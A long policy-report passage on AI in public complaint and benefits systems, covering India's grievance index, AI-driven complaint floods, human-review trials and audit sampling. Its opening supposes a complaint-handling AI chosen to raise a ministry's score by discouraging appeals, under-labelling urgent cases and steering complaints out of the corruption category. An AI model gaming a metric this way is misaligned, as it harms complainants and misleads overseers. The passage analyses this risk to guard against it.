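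In the index, a closure earns the 20.25 points only if it comes with an action report, so a ministry can't earn them just by closing complaints. The Ministry of Power closed 1,475 complaints on time in July, but only 153 of them had a report, which lowered its score. Reports are easy to write, though, especially with a language model.

If a ministry tested several versions of an AI tool for sorting complaints and drafting replies, it might keep whichever version raised its score. That version would tend to write replies that make an appeal seem pointless, because the item on appeals counts a person who gives up the same as one who is satisfied. It would force unclear complaints into a specific category, because the index deducts points for using "Others". It would label fewer difficult complaints as urgent, because 9 points depend on the share of urgent complaints the ministry resolves. It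 would also keep complaints out of the corruption category, because a ministry that has this category but receives no complaints in it gets full marks.

The department uses the index to rank ministries, not to train software, but a ministry under pressure to climb the ranking could easily use the index to select its software. Staff could learn the same habits without any software.

A fall in appeals may mean little. In July, appeals fell by 39%, from 32,269 to 19,778, while complaints rose. The change of call centre could explain this if the old one had been helping unhappy people to appeal. The Labour Ministry's appeals were equal to 29% of closed complaints in April and 16% in July. That drop added almost two points to its index score, with no sign that people had become happier.

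### Four ways to lose a complaint

Meera, an invented widow, tells the chatbot in Maithili that her husband's railway pension has not reached her account since April and that she can't afford her insulin. The railway's accounts office stopped the pension because it failed to record a form she had sent.

The chatbot might respond to the word "account" by sending Meera's complaint to her bank. An officer there checks the account, finds that it works, and closes the complaint with a reply saying so. The reply is accurate, but Meera still has no pension. Misrouting like this shows up as transfers between offices and closures with phrases like "not our jurisdiction".

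Complaints can be missorted even when few are placed in "Others". The Labour Ministry put only 56 of its 32,520 new July complaints there, which earned it full marks for categorisation. But the department read a sample of the ministry's older "Recruitment" complaints and found that most were about unpaid wages, withheld certificates and similar disputes with employers. The ministry's categories changed in June 2025, so the sorting may have improved since.

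A translation or the chatbot's summary of her story can also leave out the insulin, and her complaint then waits with the ordinary ones. Such cases don't appear in the index, which covers only complaints already labelled urgent. In July the Labour Ministry counted 101 new complaints as urgent, about 0.3%, compared with nearly 5% at the Ministry of Home Affairs. The two ministries do different work, so the gap alone doesn't prove that urgent complaints are being missed. A better warning sign would be a sudden fall in the urgent share after a new tool arrives, or a lower share in one language than in others. Somebody should also search the ordinary queue for words such as "insulin" and "eviction".

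Software that groups similar complaints could put Meera's with 400 others about a fault at the same bank. When the bank repairs the fault, an officer closes all 401 together. Grouping is still useful because, as Singh pointed out, the same complaint from different parts of the country suggests a flaw in the rules or procedures. But the officer should use the group to find the common cause, then check each person's problem before closing their complaint. Hundreds of closures in the same minute with identical text, followed by a handful of appeals, suggest that nobody checked the complaints individually.

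The last failure is a polite reply that doesn't fix the problem, and the department has found many of these in its own files. For the July report, it read about 50 action reports in each of ten common categories. It chose them at random from cases with feedback, so the sample probably over-represents unhappy people. Officers had marked complaints about frozen post office bank accounts as resolved while the accounts were still frozen. They had closed airline complaints without confirming that the refund had arrived. Some people who appealed over housing loans got the same reply again. For some wage complaints, the only recorded action was that an "email has been sent to the employer".

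A language model can turn "email sent" into three sympathetic paragraphs, so people who check only the text will find it harder to spot an empty reply. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, a note from the law firm CMS, warns that AI-written replies can also introduce errors and that their impersonal tone can make a conflict worse. The best evidence of whether a complaint has been resolved is outside the reply. Even if the reply is well written, the complaint is unresolved if the railway's records show no pension payments since April.

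### When the complainant uses AI too

Complaints to India's central ministries rose by 25% between May and July 2026, and new registrations on the portal rose by 64%. A chatbot that makes complaining easier could explain both increases, but complaints also rose by 16% from February to March, before the chatbot existed.

British officials blame the public's use of chatbots for what TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* calls an "AI clog", in which complaints have grown in number and length but budgets have not. According to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Guardian, an association of council lawyers says most complaints are now ten times as long as they used to be, and the longest known one runs to about 200 pages. A senior caseworker in one MP's office thinks about half of its emails involve AI. Some letters cite foreign court cases that don't apply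 in Britain, but staff still have to read these letters in case they contain a real grievance.

Such impressions can't establish how much of the increase AI has caused. Local Government Lawyer reports that freedom of information requests to British government bodies rose from just under 15,000 a quarter in 2022 to over 24,000 in 2025. It says the rise may be linked to chatbots, but that nobody knows what share of the requests AI wrote.

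The widest survey comes from Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI causes and that substantially strains a service. With the help of language models, they searched 12 countries, not including India, and listed 2,288 services that might be affected. They kept a service only if it met three conditions:

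1. There was a specific, plausible way for AI to make requests cheaper, such as by drafting a letter that people can submit online.
2. Official statements or another good source showed that demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
3. The government or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

After a human reviewer checked each case, 84 remained. A government source blamed AI in 58 of them. Almost all the cases involved people using a model to write text and then submitting it themselves. Longer or more complicated requests appeared in 90% of cases, and extra requests in 60%.

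Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the surges or estimate how common flooding is. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those increases began before ChatGPT was released. But they argue that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. That seems a little strong, because officials who read the same news are not fully independent, and an agency with a backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own staffing. The study is good evidence that many governments believe they have this problem, but weaker evidence of how large it is.

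Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, are the closest case to benefit claims. Some of these courts attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-written claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. People now respond more often when an agency refuses them money, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances of winning have improved.

One can see this rise as better access to justice. Many people put up with wrong decisions because they couldn't write a formal letter or afford someone who could, and the old caseload was manageable because they didn't complain. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), from the British civic technology group mySociety, describes such barriers as a form of rationing. But the rise also gives staff more to read in the same hours, and people with urgent cases wait behind 200-page letters.

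The share of complaints upheld would help to show whether the extra complaints are well founded or mostly add work. Suppose an office received 1,000 complaints last year and upheld 300, and this year it receives 1,550. If it upholds 465, the rate is still 30%, and the extra complaints are as well founded as the old ones. If it again upholds 300, the rate falls to 19%, and the extra complaints have mostly added work. The office should have somebody recheck a sample of its rejections, because the rate may also fall if tired staff reject good complaints.

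### Friction or capacity

Governments can respond by making complaints harder to submit or by becoming able to handle more of them. Fees, identity checks, limits on the number of submissions and compulsory appointments are quick to introduce and have worked in earlier surges, but they deter poorer people and those with weak digital skills first. Increasing capacity avoids this but takes money and often years. In the 84 cases, governments had added barriers in 14 and introduced AI tools of their own in 21. Schmitz and colleagues expect barriers to become the default, because they may be the only measure available once a surge has begun.

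Some extra steps for citizens do little harm. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, noted in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that some requests misquote the law. Its *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* offers public bodies a notice for their websites. The notice asks people who draft with AI to check that the final text reflects what they actually need, which takes an honest requester about a minute.

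Some British bodies now cap the length of complaints or require a template. A good template would help Meera, with questions about what went wrong, when it started, what she wants and whether she is going without food or medicine. A word limit alone might lead her to leave out any mention of the insulin. An agency could ask for a one-page statement and accept attachments of any length, so that staff can read the statement first and check the attachments when they need to.

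Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. The summaries could leave out parts of a complaint, and this would be harder to deal with because the original may be padded with text its sender never read closely. The council should at least keep the original email attached to the summary, and ask the complainant to confirm a one-line version of her complaint before anyone answers it.

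mySociety recommends turning individual complaints into collective fixes. If 500 people complain that the same form is unclear, rewriting the form helps all of them and prevents the next 500 complaints. India has a channel for this. Between February 2025 and July 2026, secretaries, the most senior civil servants in each ministry, held 398 review meetings, which resolved 1,878 cases and took up 63 systemic policy issues. That is small next to more than 200,000 complaints a month, but one corrected rule can be worth thousands of replies.

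### Measures that are harder to game

An agency should track how many closed complaints come back. Counting only appeals understates this, because some people file again under a new case number. If an office closes 1,000 complaints and 120 people appeal while another 80 refile about the same problem, its reopening rate is 20%, not 12%. Separate rates for each language and channel would show whether complaints that a chatbot has sorted come back more often than the rest.

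The rate should prompt an investigation rather than an automatic penalty, because a penalty would lead officials to discourage people from coming back. India could improve its index by counting only successful appeals instead of all appeals. But ministries decide their own appeals, so this change would give them a reason to reject more of them, and someone outside the ministry would need to recheck some of the rejections.

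Reopening rates don't include people who give up, so somebody must also check closed complaints that nobody has contested. The secretary of India's Department of Financial Services has personally reviewed 20 randomly selected closed complaints every month since January 2024, according to webindia123's *Finance Ministry strengthens pension grievance redressal through senior-level monitoring* (2026). Twenty cases are too few to measure an error rate, but they show a senior official what the department's replies are like. The reviewer should telephone the person who complained and check that the payment or repair was made, since the file will usually contain a satisfactory report either way.

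Sorting errors are easiest to catch before the complaint is sent. The May report's description of Samadhan Didi does not mention a chance to change the chosen category. The chatbot should read its choice back in plain words: "I will send this to your bank, as a problem with your account. Is that right?" Meera could answer that the bank is fine and the railway has stopped paying her. The chatbot should then follow her correction. If she says she doesn't know, a person should sort the complaint.

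People choose wrong categories too, and some will call everything urgent. The system should record both the chatbot's choice and the complainant's, along with her original words or recording. An office that receives a complaint by mistake should have to pass it on instead of closing it, and the 21 days should still run from the day she first complained. The office that solves the problem can record which choice was right. After a few thousand complaints, the department would know how often to trust the chatbot over the person using it, and for which kinds of complaint.

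## Designing human review that catches errors

An official who reviews a model's work has to know when to trust it. The Home Office answers criticism of its asylum tools by pointing out that a human decides, which assumes that the human can do this. Two recent randomised experiments examined how well benefits workers do it. In Los Angeles, caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. In Colorado, adjudicators improved on a model's drafts but on average did no better with the model than without it.

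### Caseworkers with a chatbot

For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food assistance. These caseworkers advise clients but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, with four or five options each. The researchers based the questions on mistakes agencies often make in real cases, so most were hard. In one, an elderly client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from her income, which the rules allow only for clients who are elderly or have a disability.

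The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with each question. OpenAI models had written the suggestions beforehand, and the researchers had picked a correct one for every question and a plausible wrong one for some. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%, so the results should stay useful longer than those from a test of one particular model.

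| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

Guessing would have scored 20–25%. Even the poor chatbots helped on average, but a nearly perfect chatbot helped only slightly more than a fairly good one. Caseworkers with the nearly perfect chatbot each saw at most two wrong suggestions, yet on average they got almost 11 of the 45 questions wrong. The average caseworker in that group must therefore have rejected a correct suggestion about nine times. This failure to follow correct suggestions is called underreliance. It was worst on hard questions, where caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored only 65%.

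Caseworkers also followed bad advice. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone scored 38%, those who saw a correct suggestion scored 72.9%, and those who saw a wrong one scored 18.5%.

As a group, the caseworkers trusted the chatbot both too little and too much. People who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones will make both mistakes. The correlation between how accurate caseworkers thought their chatbot was and how accurate it was in fact was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

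Telling staff to trust the chatbot more would therefore help if it is accurate but do harm if it isn't. An agency can test the chatbot's accuracy and tell staff the results. Gosciak and colleagues suggest this, along with quoting the relevant policy beside each answer so that caseworkers can check it, but their experiment tested neither idea. They are wary of general warnings that a chatbot may be wrong, because these can also make people distrust correct answers.

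The chatbot did not save time. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with it and 38 without it, although they didn't have to type anything to get a suggestion.

### How good a chatbot has to be

The harm from a wrong suggestion depended on how well caseworkers did without help. The first three columns of percentages below come from the study. The last column, calculated from them, gives the minimum accuracy a chatbot needs to avoid lowering caseworkers' scores.

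| Difficulty | Questions | Working alone | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

If the chatbot is right a share *p* of the time, a caseworker's expected score on easy questions is 85.4*p* + 29.7(1 − *p*). She does as well as she would alone when this equals 75, so

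*p* = (75 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7) = 0.81.

A chatbot that got 70% of easy questions right would lower her score from 75% to about 69%. On hard questions, she gets so few right on her own that even a bad chatbot would help her.

The 81% break-even point is rough because it rests on only four questions, and it is probably too high. The researchers classed questions as easy or hard by how well the group without a chatbot did on them, and for some questions that group was only about eight people. A few questions will have looked easy because those people happened to guess well. If caseworkers would really have scored 70% alone, the break-even point falls to 72%. The researchers also chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they could find, and staff might catch clumsier ones more often. On the other hand, the calculation treats all mistakes as equal, and wrongly discouraging a client from applying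 does more damage than most.

The large gap between easy and hard questions is more believable than the exact figures. It suggests that an agency should test a chatbot separately on the questions its staff already answer well, because an average score can hide a problem there. The study grew out of a real chatbot that Nava, a company, made for caseworkers. The chatbot got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% when the researchers rewrote them as open questions, which are closer to what a caseworker would type.

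The experiment was also artificial in ways that could have made caseworkers look worse at checking than they are. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, while at work they could open the manual or ask a colleague. The suggestions cited no sources. Participants said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. About 37% failed an attention check, a question with instructions to pick an answer nobody would otherwise choose. But excluding them gave similar results, and tired staff with a queue of clients may not be much more attentive than they were.

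### The Colorado trial

Unlike the Los Angeles caseworkers, the adjudicators in Colorado were better at the task than the model. Magesh and colleagues gave eight of them past claims from people who had quit their jobs, as Dana Whitlock did, and asked them to write the questions they would send to the worker and the employer. Each adjudicator worked one week with the drafting tool and one week without it, in random order. The plan was for two adjudicators to handle each of the 200 claims with the tool and two without it. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

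All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. It saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference indistinguishable from chance, though half of the adjudicators thought it saved time. Some simple claims went faster, but on complicated ones editing the draft took up the time saved. Questionnaires written with the tool were slightly longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, and reviewers liked them about as much as those written without it.

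The tool looked much better when reviewers compared the model's unedited drafts with the questions Colorado had originally sent on these claims. They preferred the drafts in 54% of the 90 comparisons and the old questions in 31%. With so few comparisons, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two were equally good. Still, an agency that had asked its staff's opinion and compared the drafts with old files would probably have bought the tool.

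The trial's adjudicators also beat the old questions when they worked alone, by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, since managers had a say in choosing them. Their working conditions may have helped, since they had no backlog and the trial software showed them all the relevant facts in one place. Or they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The trial cannot separate these explanations. If the working conditions were responsible, Colorado could get much of the improvement from a better screen and smaller caseloads, without a language model.

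The tool may have made the adjudicators more consistent. Two of them said it often suggested topics they would have missed. When these two worked without it, reviewers strongly preferred their colleagues' questionnaires, but that preference disappeared when the two used the tool. This matters because a claimant's chances should not depend on who opens the file. But the finding rests on only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers. A trial with newly hired adjudicators, who are the most likely to need the help, would be a better test.

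Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged in 22% of cases and discarded nearly all of it in 1%. Reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. Magesh and colleagues therefore found no evidence of too much or too little reliance on the model. The editing is encouraging, but the researchers did not plant any errors, so we don't know whether an adjudicator would have noticed a draft that missed the one question the claim depended on.

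In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI, and their findings help to explain the difference between the two trials. The combination tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Colorado's tool used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, because claimants' data could not leave the state's computers. With a much stronger model, its adjudicators could replace good answers with worse ones, as the caseworkers in Los Angeles did.

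### Automation bias among officials

Research on other officials, much of it collected in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), has also found both too much and too little trust in algorithms. London police who used live facial recognition overestimated how often its matches were correct by a factor of about three, an example of automation bias. American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores that favour release and keep the defendant in jail. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so the power to overrule can introduce bias as well as correct it.

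In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. This may be because they also had the caller's account of what was happening in the family.

Training seems to help a little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less prone to automation bias than a similar sample of the public, and attributes this to their training. But people who apply to West Point and get in may differ from the public in other ways. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

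An older experiment suggests that training may do little about omissions. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor automated systems in a flight simulation. Training made them less likely to obey a wrong instruction, but no less likely to overlook a problem that the automation had failed to report. Overlooking an email that a summary leaves out is the same kind of mistake.

### The case against relying on reviewers

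Green examined 41 laws and policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require the official's involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that they all depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's errors, which people mostly cannot do. Officials can usually overrule an algorithm already, but they tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

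He also thinks these policies do harm, because they reassure the public that a flawed system is safe and shift the blame to the person using it when it fails. Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although by his own estimate the software was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the vendors had chosen to use it, but the detective and a commanding officer were punished. A benefits agency could likewise blame an adjudicator who signs forty decisions a day because her manager expects it.

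Some of the policies are also contradictory. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, then upheld one man's sentence because he would have received the same one without it. As Green points out, a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

Under one proposal, an agency would have to publish a report before adopting an algorithm, showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that its staff can oversee it. The report would draw on experiments with ordinary people and then with practitioners, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. For decisions that need a lot of discretion, people would decide without an algorithm by default.

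Most of his evidence concerns risk scores, which are unusually hard to check. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, but Dana's adjudicator can open the file and find the email. The Colorado adjudicators' edits also show that officials can improve a model's text when they know the work. His claim that people cannot provide reliable oversight therefore seems too strong for summaries and drafts. But he is right that agencies should have to prove that their reviewers catch errors, especially since a British claimant has almost no way to disprove a public body's statement that human oversight was meaningful, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025). LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), which is guidance for London's public bodies, calls for review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent", and managers need to test a review to know whether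 it meets that description.

### Is a human decision worth having anyway?

If people are poor at correcting machines, claimants might be better off with a good machine alone. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four reasons for a right to a human decision: human decisions might be more accurate, let the person take part and hear reasons, treat each case individually, and prevent wider harms, such as giving the state too much power. He concludes that none justifies a general right. Instead he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, that would require the system to meet standards of due process, privacy and equality.

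If a machine wrongly refuses 5% of claims and officials wrongly refuse 15%, a right to a human decision entitles claimants to the less accurate system. Huq also doubts that people treat claimants with more dignity. Cary Coglianese, who defends this accuracy argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, quotes him on the indignity of having one's flaws "aired and evaluated by a powerful stranger", who may also act out of dislike. Some of the applicants Jo and colleagues interviewed felt similarly. Coglianese thinks the public may eventually demand machine decisions where they work better.

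Huq is sceptical of letting people appeal a machine's decision to an official. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he gives the example of school grades. If most of the parents who object are wealthy, their children's low grades were correct, and officials give in, appeals will increase the number of wrong grades. Appeals could also make benefit decisions less accurate if confident claimants with weak cases appeal and people with strong cases give up. But wrongly refusing a benefit usually does more harm than wrongly paying one.

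The main objection to Huq is that accuracy is not all that matters. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that a machine's decision can be an injustice even if human experts agree that it was right. When somebody's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. This argument fits Karim's asylum claim, in which a mistake could send him back to the police who burned his arm. It fits a dispute over a few weeks of unemployment benefit less clearly. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that algorithms rely too heavily on what can be counted and are not ready for the moral side of judging people, though they concede that people often review algorithmic output badly. Together these points support having an official decide from the evidence rather than approve a recommendation.

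The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Huq includes welfare among the areas where machines could decide, but he excludes decisions that involve ethical judgement. Whether Dana had a good reason to leave a care home that had one person on duty at night is partly an ethical question. Huq was also writing about models that predict one measurable outcome, and no comparable measure exists for whether a reason is good enough.

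A right to a human decision would not protect Dana much on its own. About 44% of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even when staff took part. A well-calibrated model wouldn't necessarily protect her either, since it could be right about 97% of claimants and wrong about her. Where a claim needs an official's judgement, as hers does, the agency should have to show that the official makes better decisions with the model than without it.

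### What to measure

Constant agreement with a machine can be a sign that nobody is really checking, and some regulators treat it as one. But frequent disagreement doesn't prove that the review is good. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and reviewers overrule 100 of the 1,000. If 30 of those 100 were wrong and 70 were right, the reviewers have missed 20 errors and added 70 new ones, leaving 90 wrong decisions instead of 50.

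An agency therefore has to count both the errors that reviewers catch and the correct outputs that they reject. Rejecting a correct summary matters less than rejecting a correct recommendation to pay. An adjudicator who distrusts the summary will just read the transcript, but a claimant can lose her benefit if the recommendation is rejected.

### Five designs

**Judging before seeing the output.** The official writes down her own answer before the software shows her the model's. Green cites experiments in which this design improved the decisions people made with algorithms. In one of them, from 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that chose its software by asking staff what they liked would probably reject them. Staff preferences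 were also a poor guide in Colorado, where adjudicators liked a tool that did not help them on average.

The design suits recommendations, because the official has to think about the case anyway. It is harder to use with summaries, because she would have to read the whole file first. If she conducted the interview, she can list the main facts from memory before she opens the summary. Karim's adjudicator might write "print shop, arrest, burned arm, moved to capital" and then notice that the summary doesn't mention the arm. If she didn't conduct the interview, the agency could ask her to read the full transcript before the summary in a random tenth of cases.

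Skitka and colleagues found that two people watching the same automation in a flight simulation made the same kinds of mistake as often as one person did. A second reader of a benefits file is more likely to help if she sees neither the model's output nor the first official's decision. Two people who each independently miss an important letter 20% of the time will both miss it only 4% of the time, but they will almost always both miss it if they read a summary that leaves it out.

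A second full reading doubles the cost, so agencies will want to ration it. They could send a file to a second reader whenever the first official's own answer differed from the model's. That would miss cases in which both made the same mistake, so agencies should also send a second reader some of the files on which the official and the model agreed.

The Los Angeles experiment shows that planted errors can measure how often people follow wrong suggestions, because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. As models improve, real errors will become rarer, and reviewers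 may miss a larger share of those that remain.

The Los Angeles experiment did not examine whether planting errors makes reviewers better at finding real ones, so an agency that plants errors should measure this. It must also keep planted errors from reaching claimants. The safest way is to plant them in closed files and mix those files into the reviewer's queue. If the agency uses live files, the software should reveal the error before the reviewer can save her decision. Managers should use the results to improve the software and the workload. If they use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will start looking for traps instead of reading the evidence.

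**Time allowances.** Neither of the two trials compared shorter and longer allowances. Colorado's adjudicators had no backlog and did good work. Having enough time may have helped, but their skill or the presence of researchers could also explain the quality of their work. A 50-page transcript with 300 words a page takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute. At that speed, a referee could read about four pages in the five minutes that Nevada forecast for a whole appeal.

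An agency should measure how long a proper check takes and set caseloads to match. Many agencies will be tempted instead to cut staff in advance by the number of hours the vendor has promised to save. If they do, reviewers will have to skim, whatever their instructions are.

**Authority to overrule without penalty.** Authority to overrule an algorithm has done little good by itself, since judges and other officials already have it and often use it badly. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval when an official overrules an algorithm, but nothing when the official agrees. This rule could prevent careless overruling, but it also makes agreeing the quickest way to finish a case. Green lists it among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

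A fairer version would ask officials for one sentence of reasons whether they agree or disagree with the model, and a supervisor would check a random selection of both. The agency should not set a target for agreement or disagreement. If an official overrules the model for a sensible reason and turns out to be wrong, the mistake should count against her no more than wrongly following the model would. In Dana's case, the sentence might be "Recommendation says no evidence of a warning, but see her email to the manager in the file." Writing it takes less than a minute, and it would also alert the agency that the model had missed a document.

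## Auditing the system before and after launch

Only an audit can show how often a model drops evidence. Governments have audited ordinary benefit decisions for decades, and much of the method applies to language models.

### Due process as quality control

Appeals correct decisions one at a time. In Australia, the tribunal rulings against income averaging helped only the people who had appealed. In 1974 Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of disability benefits, argued that due process is therefore partly a matter of management, and that an agency that decides claims in bulk owes people both a hearing and a system that it checks for accuracy, fairness and delay. Ho and colleagues base their case for testing AI on this idea.

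The weakness of auditing is that managers improve whatever the law makes them count. In food assistance, federal rules require measurement of both payment errors and wrongful denials, but only payment errors can cost a state money. A state that chose a model to protect its budget would prefer one that denies too many claims.

The federal audit of unemployment decisions is a better model because it also scores fact-finding and written reasons, but its samples are small. If 75 of the 100 determinations sampled from a large state in one quarter pass, the state's true pass rate could be between about 65% and 83%, so that sample can't show whether the state meets the required 75%.

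The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), America's tax agency, has one of the longest-running audits of official advice. GAO, Congress's audit agency, began checking the IRS's telephone answers in the 1970s, and in 1987 it found 38% of answers wrong or incomplete. The IRS disliked GAO's methods and built its own programme of test calls in 1988, which GAO confirmed was reliable a year later. In 2023 the IRS reported about 90% accuracy, but the questions had changed since 1987, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

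### Before launch

The agency should write down its standard before anyone sees a result. Georgia's labour department announced that its chatbot "accurately identified requests 99% of the time", but that figure doesn't measure whether the chatbot answered them. When Ho and colleagues asked it which documents a claimant needs, it couldn't answer. A usable standard for case summaries would count a summary as a failure if it leaves out or misstates a fact that could change the decision, and would require the model's summaries to fail no more often than those adjudicators write. To apply this standard, the agency first has to measure how often its adjudicators' summaries fail. If 5% of them do, no more than 5% of the model's may.

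Next the agency needs a test set, mainly of old files that it got wrong, such as denials that judges overturned and complaints that an ombudsman upheld. For each file, two experienced adjudicators list the facts that a summary must contain. Karim's list would include his burned arm and the officer's visit to the neighbour. Because these files are unusually difficult, the failure rate on them doesn't indicate the rate in everyday work. The agency should withhold half of the files from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the prompt until the system summarized those particular files correctly. It should also replace real names with invented ones instead of deleting them, since deleted names confused the model in the Canadian child welfare study.

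The model should then run alongside normal work for a few weeks without affecting it. The software stores each output where the adjudicator can't see it, and she decides as usual. If the model recommends outcomes and the two disagree, a third person judges the file without knowing which answer is the model's, because the adjudicator may be wrong. Even a small trial like this would have exposed Michigan's fraud system, since most of its automatic findings were wrong.

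A silent trial can't show how staff will use the output, so the agency should launch in stages and choose by lottery who gets the tool first. The rest form the comparison group. Old files are a poor substitute for this group, since Colorado's adjudicators did better than the old questionnaires even without the tool. A lottery among claims is simple, but an adjudicator who learns from the tool on some claims may do better on others without it, which hides part of the tool's effect. A lottery among adjudicators avoids this problem but requires more adjudicators.

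The agency must also record whether people use the tool. In 1989 the IRS piloted a program that guided telephone staff through the questions to ask, and early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. GAO then pointed out that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further funding until the IRS did more testing.

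The number of phone calls is a misleading measure of a chatbot's success. Ho and colleagues imagine 15,000 people with questions, only 10,000 of whom used to phone. A good chatbot might mainly help the other 5,000, in which case calls would not fall.

### How many cases to check

After launch, someone has to keep checking a random sample of live cases. Open Rights Group estimated the Home Office's checking rate at 0.3%. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 summaries would check 30. If three of them failed, the best estimate of the failure rate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 27%, or about 200 to 2,700 defective summaries.

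The number of checks needed, *n*, depends on the expected failure rate, *p*, and the margin of error the agency will accept, *d*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

To estimate a rate of 9% to within two percentage points, the agency needs

3.84 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.02² ≈ 790 checks.

| Summaries checked | Failures found | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2% to 27% |
| 100 | 9 | 4% to 16% |
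| 300 | 27 | 6% to 13% |
| 790 | 71 | 7% to 11% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the caseload. The agency would need about 730 checks for 10,000 summaries and only 790 for ten million. The percentage checked is therefore a poor measure of an audit. Checking just 0.3% of a million summaries would mean 3,000 checks, which is more than enough.

Finding no defective summaries in a sample doesn't prove that the system produces none. If 1% of summaries were defective, the chance of checking 300 and finding no defects would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 checks without a defect suggest a defect rate below about 1%, while 30 suggest only that it is below about 10%.

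These ranges also assume that the checkers notice every defect. If they miss a third, a true rate of 9% will look like 6%, however many summaries they read. The agency can estimate how many they miss by mixing in a few summaries with known gaps.

### Groups that an average hides

Suppose 5% of claimants were interviewed in Spanish, and 20% of their summaries are defective, compared with 8.4% of everyone else's. The overall rate is

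0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 8.4% = 9%.

A random sample of 790 would include about 40 Spanish cases, of which perhaps eight would fail. Eight failures in 40 are compatible with a true rate from 9% to 36%, so the auditor couldn't be sure that Spanish speakers fared worse. With 400 Spanish cases and the same failure rate, the range would narrow to between 16% and 24%. Each language or group of claimants therefore needs its own sample. The agency can still calculate an overall rate by weighting each group by its share of claims, as in the sum above.

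If each transcript takes an hour to read, checking 400 for each of ten groups would occupy more than two full-time staff for a year. An agency could start with the groups for which it has most reason to expect problems, then cover the rest in turn.

Samples of finished cases also leave out people who gave up. Suppose 10,000 people start an application with a chatbot's help and 8,500 finish it. An audit finds mistakes in 5% of the finished claims, which affects 425 people. If a third of the 1,500 who stopped did so because the chatbot gave them a wrong answer, another 500 people were harmed, and more than half of all those harmed were never in the sample. Unfinished applications often include a telephone number, so the agency can call a random selection of the people who stopped, ask why, and check its wage records to see whether they had earned enough to qualify.

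### When the model changes

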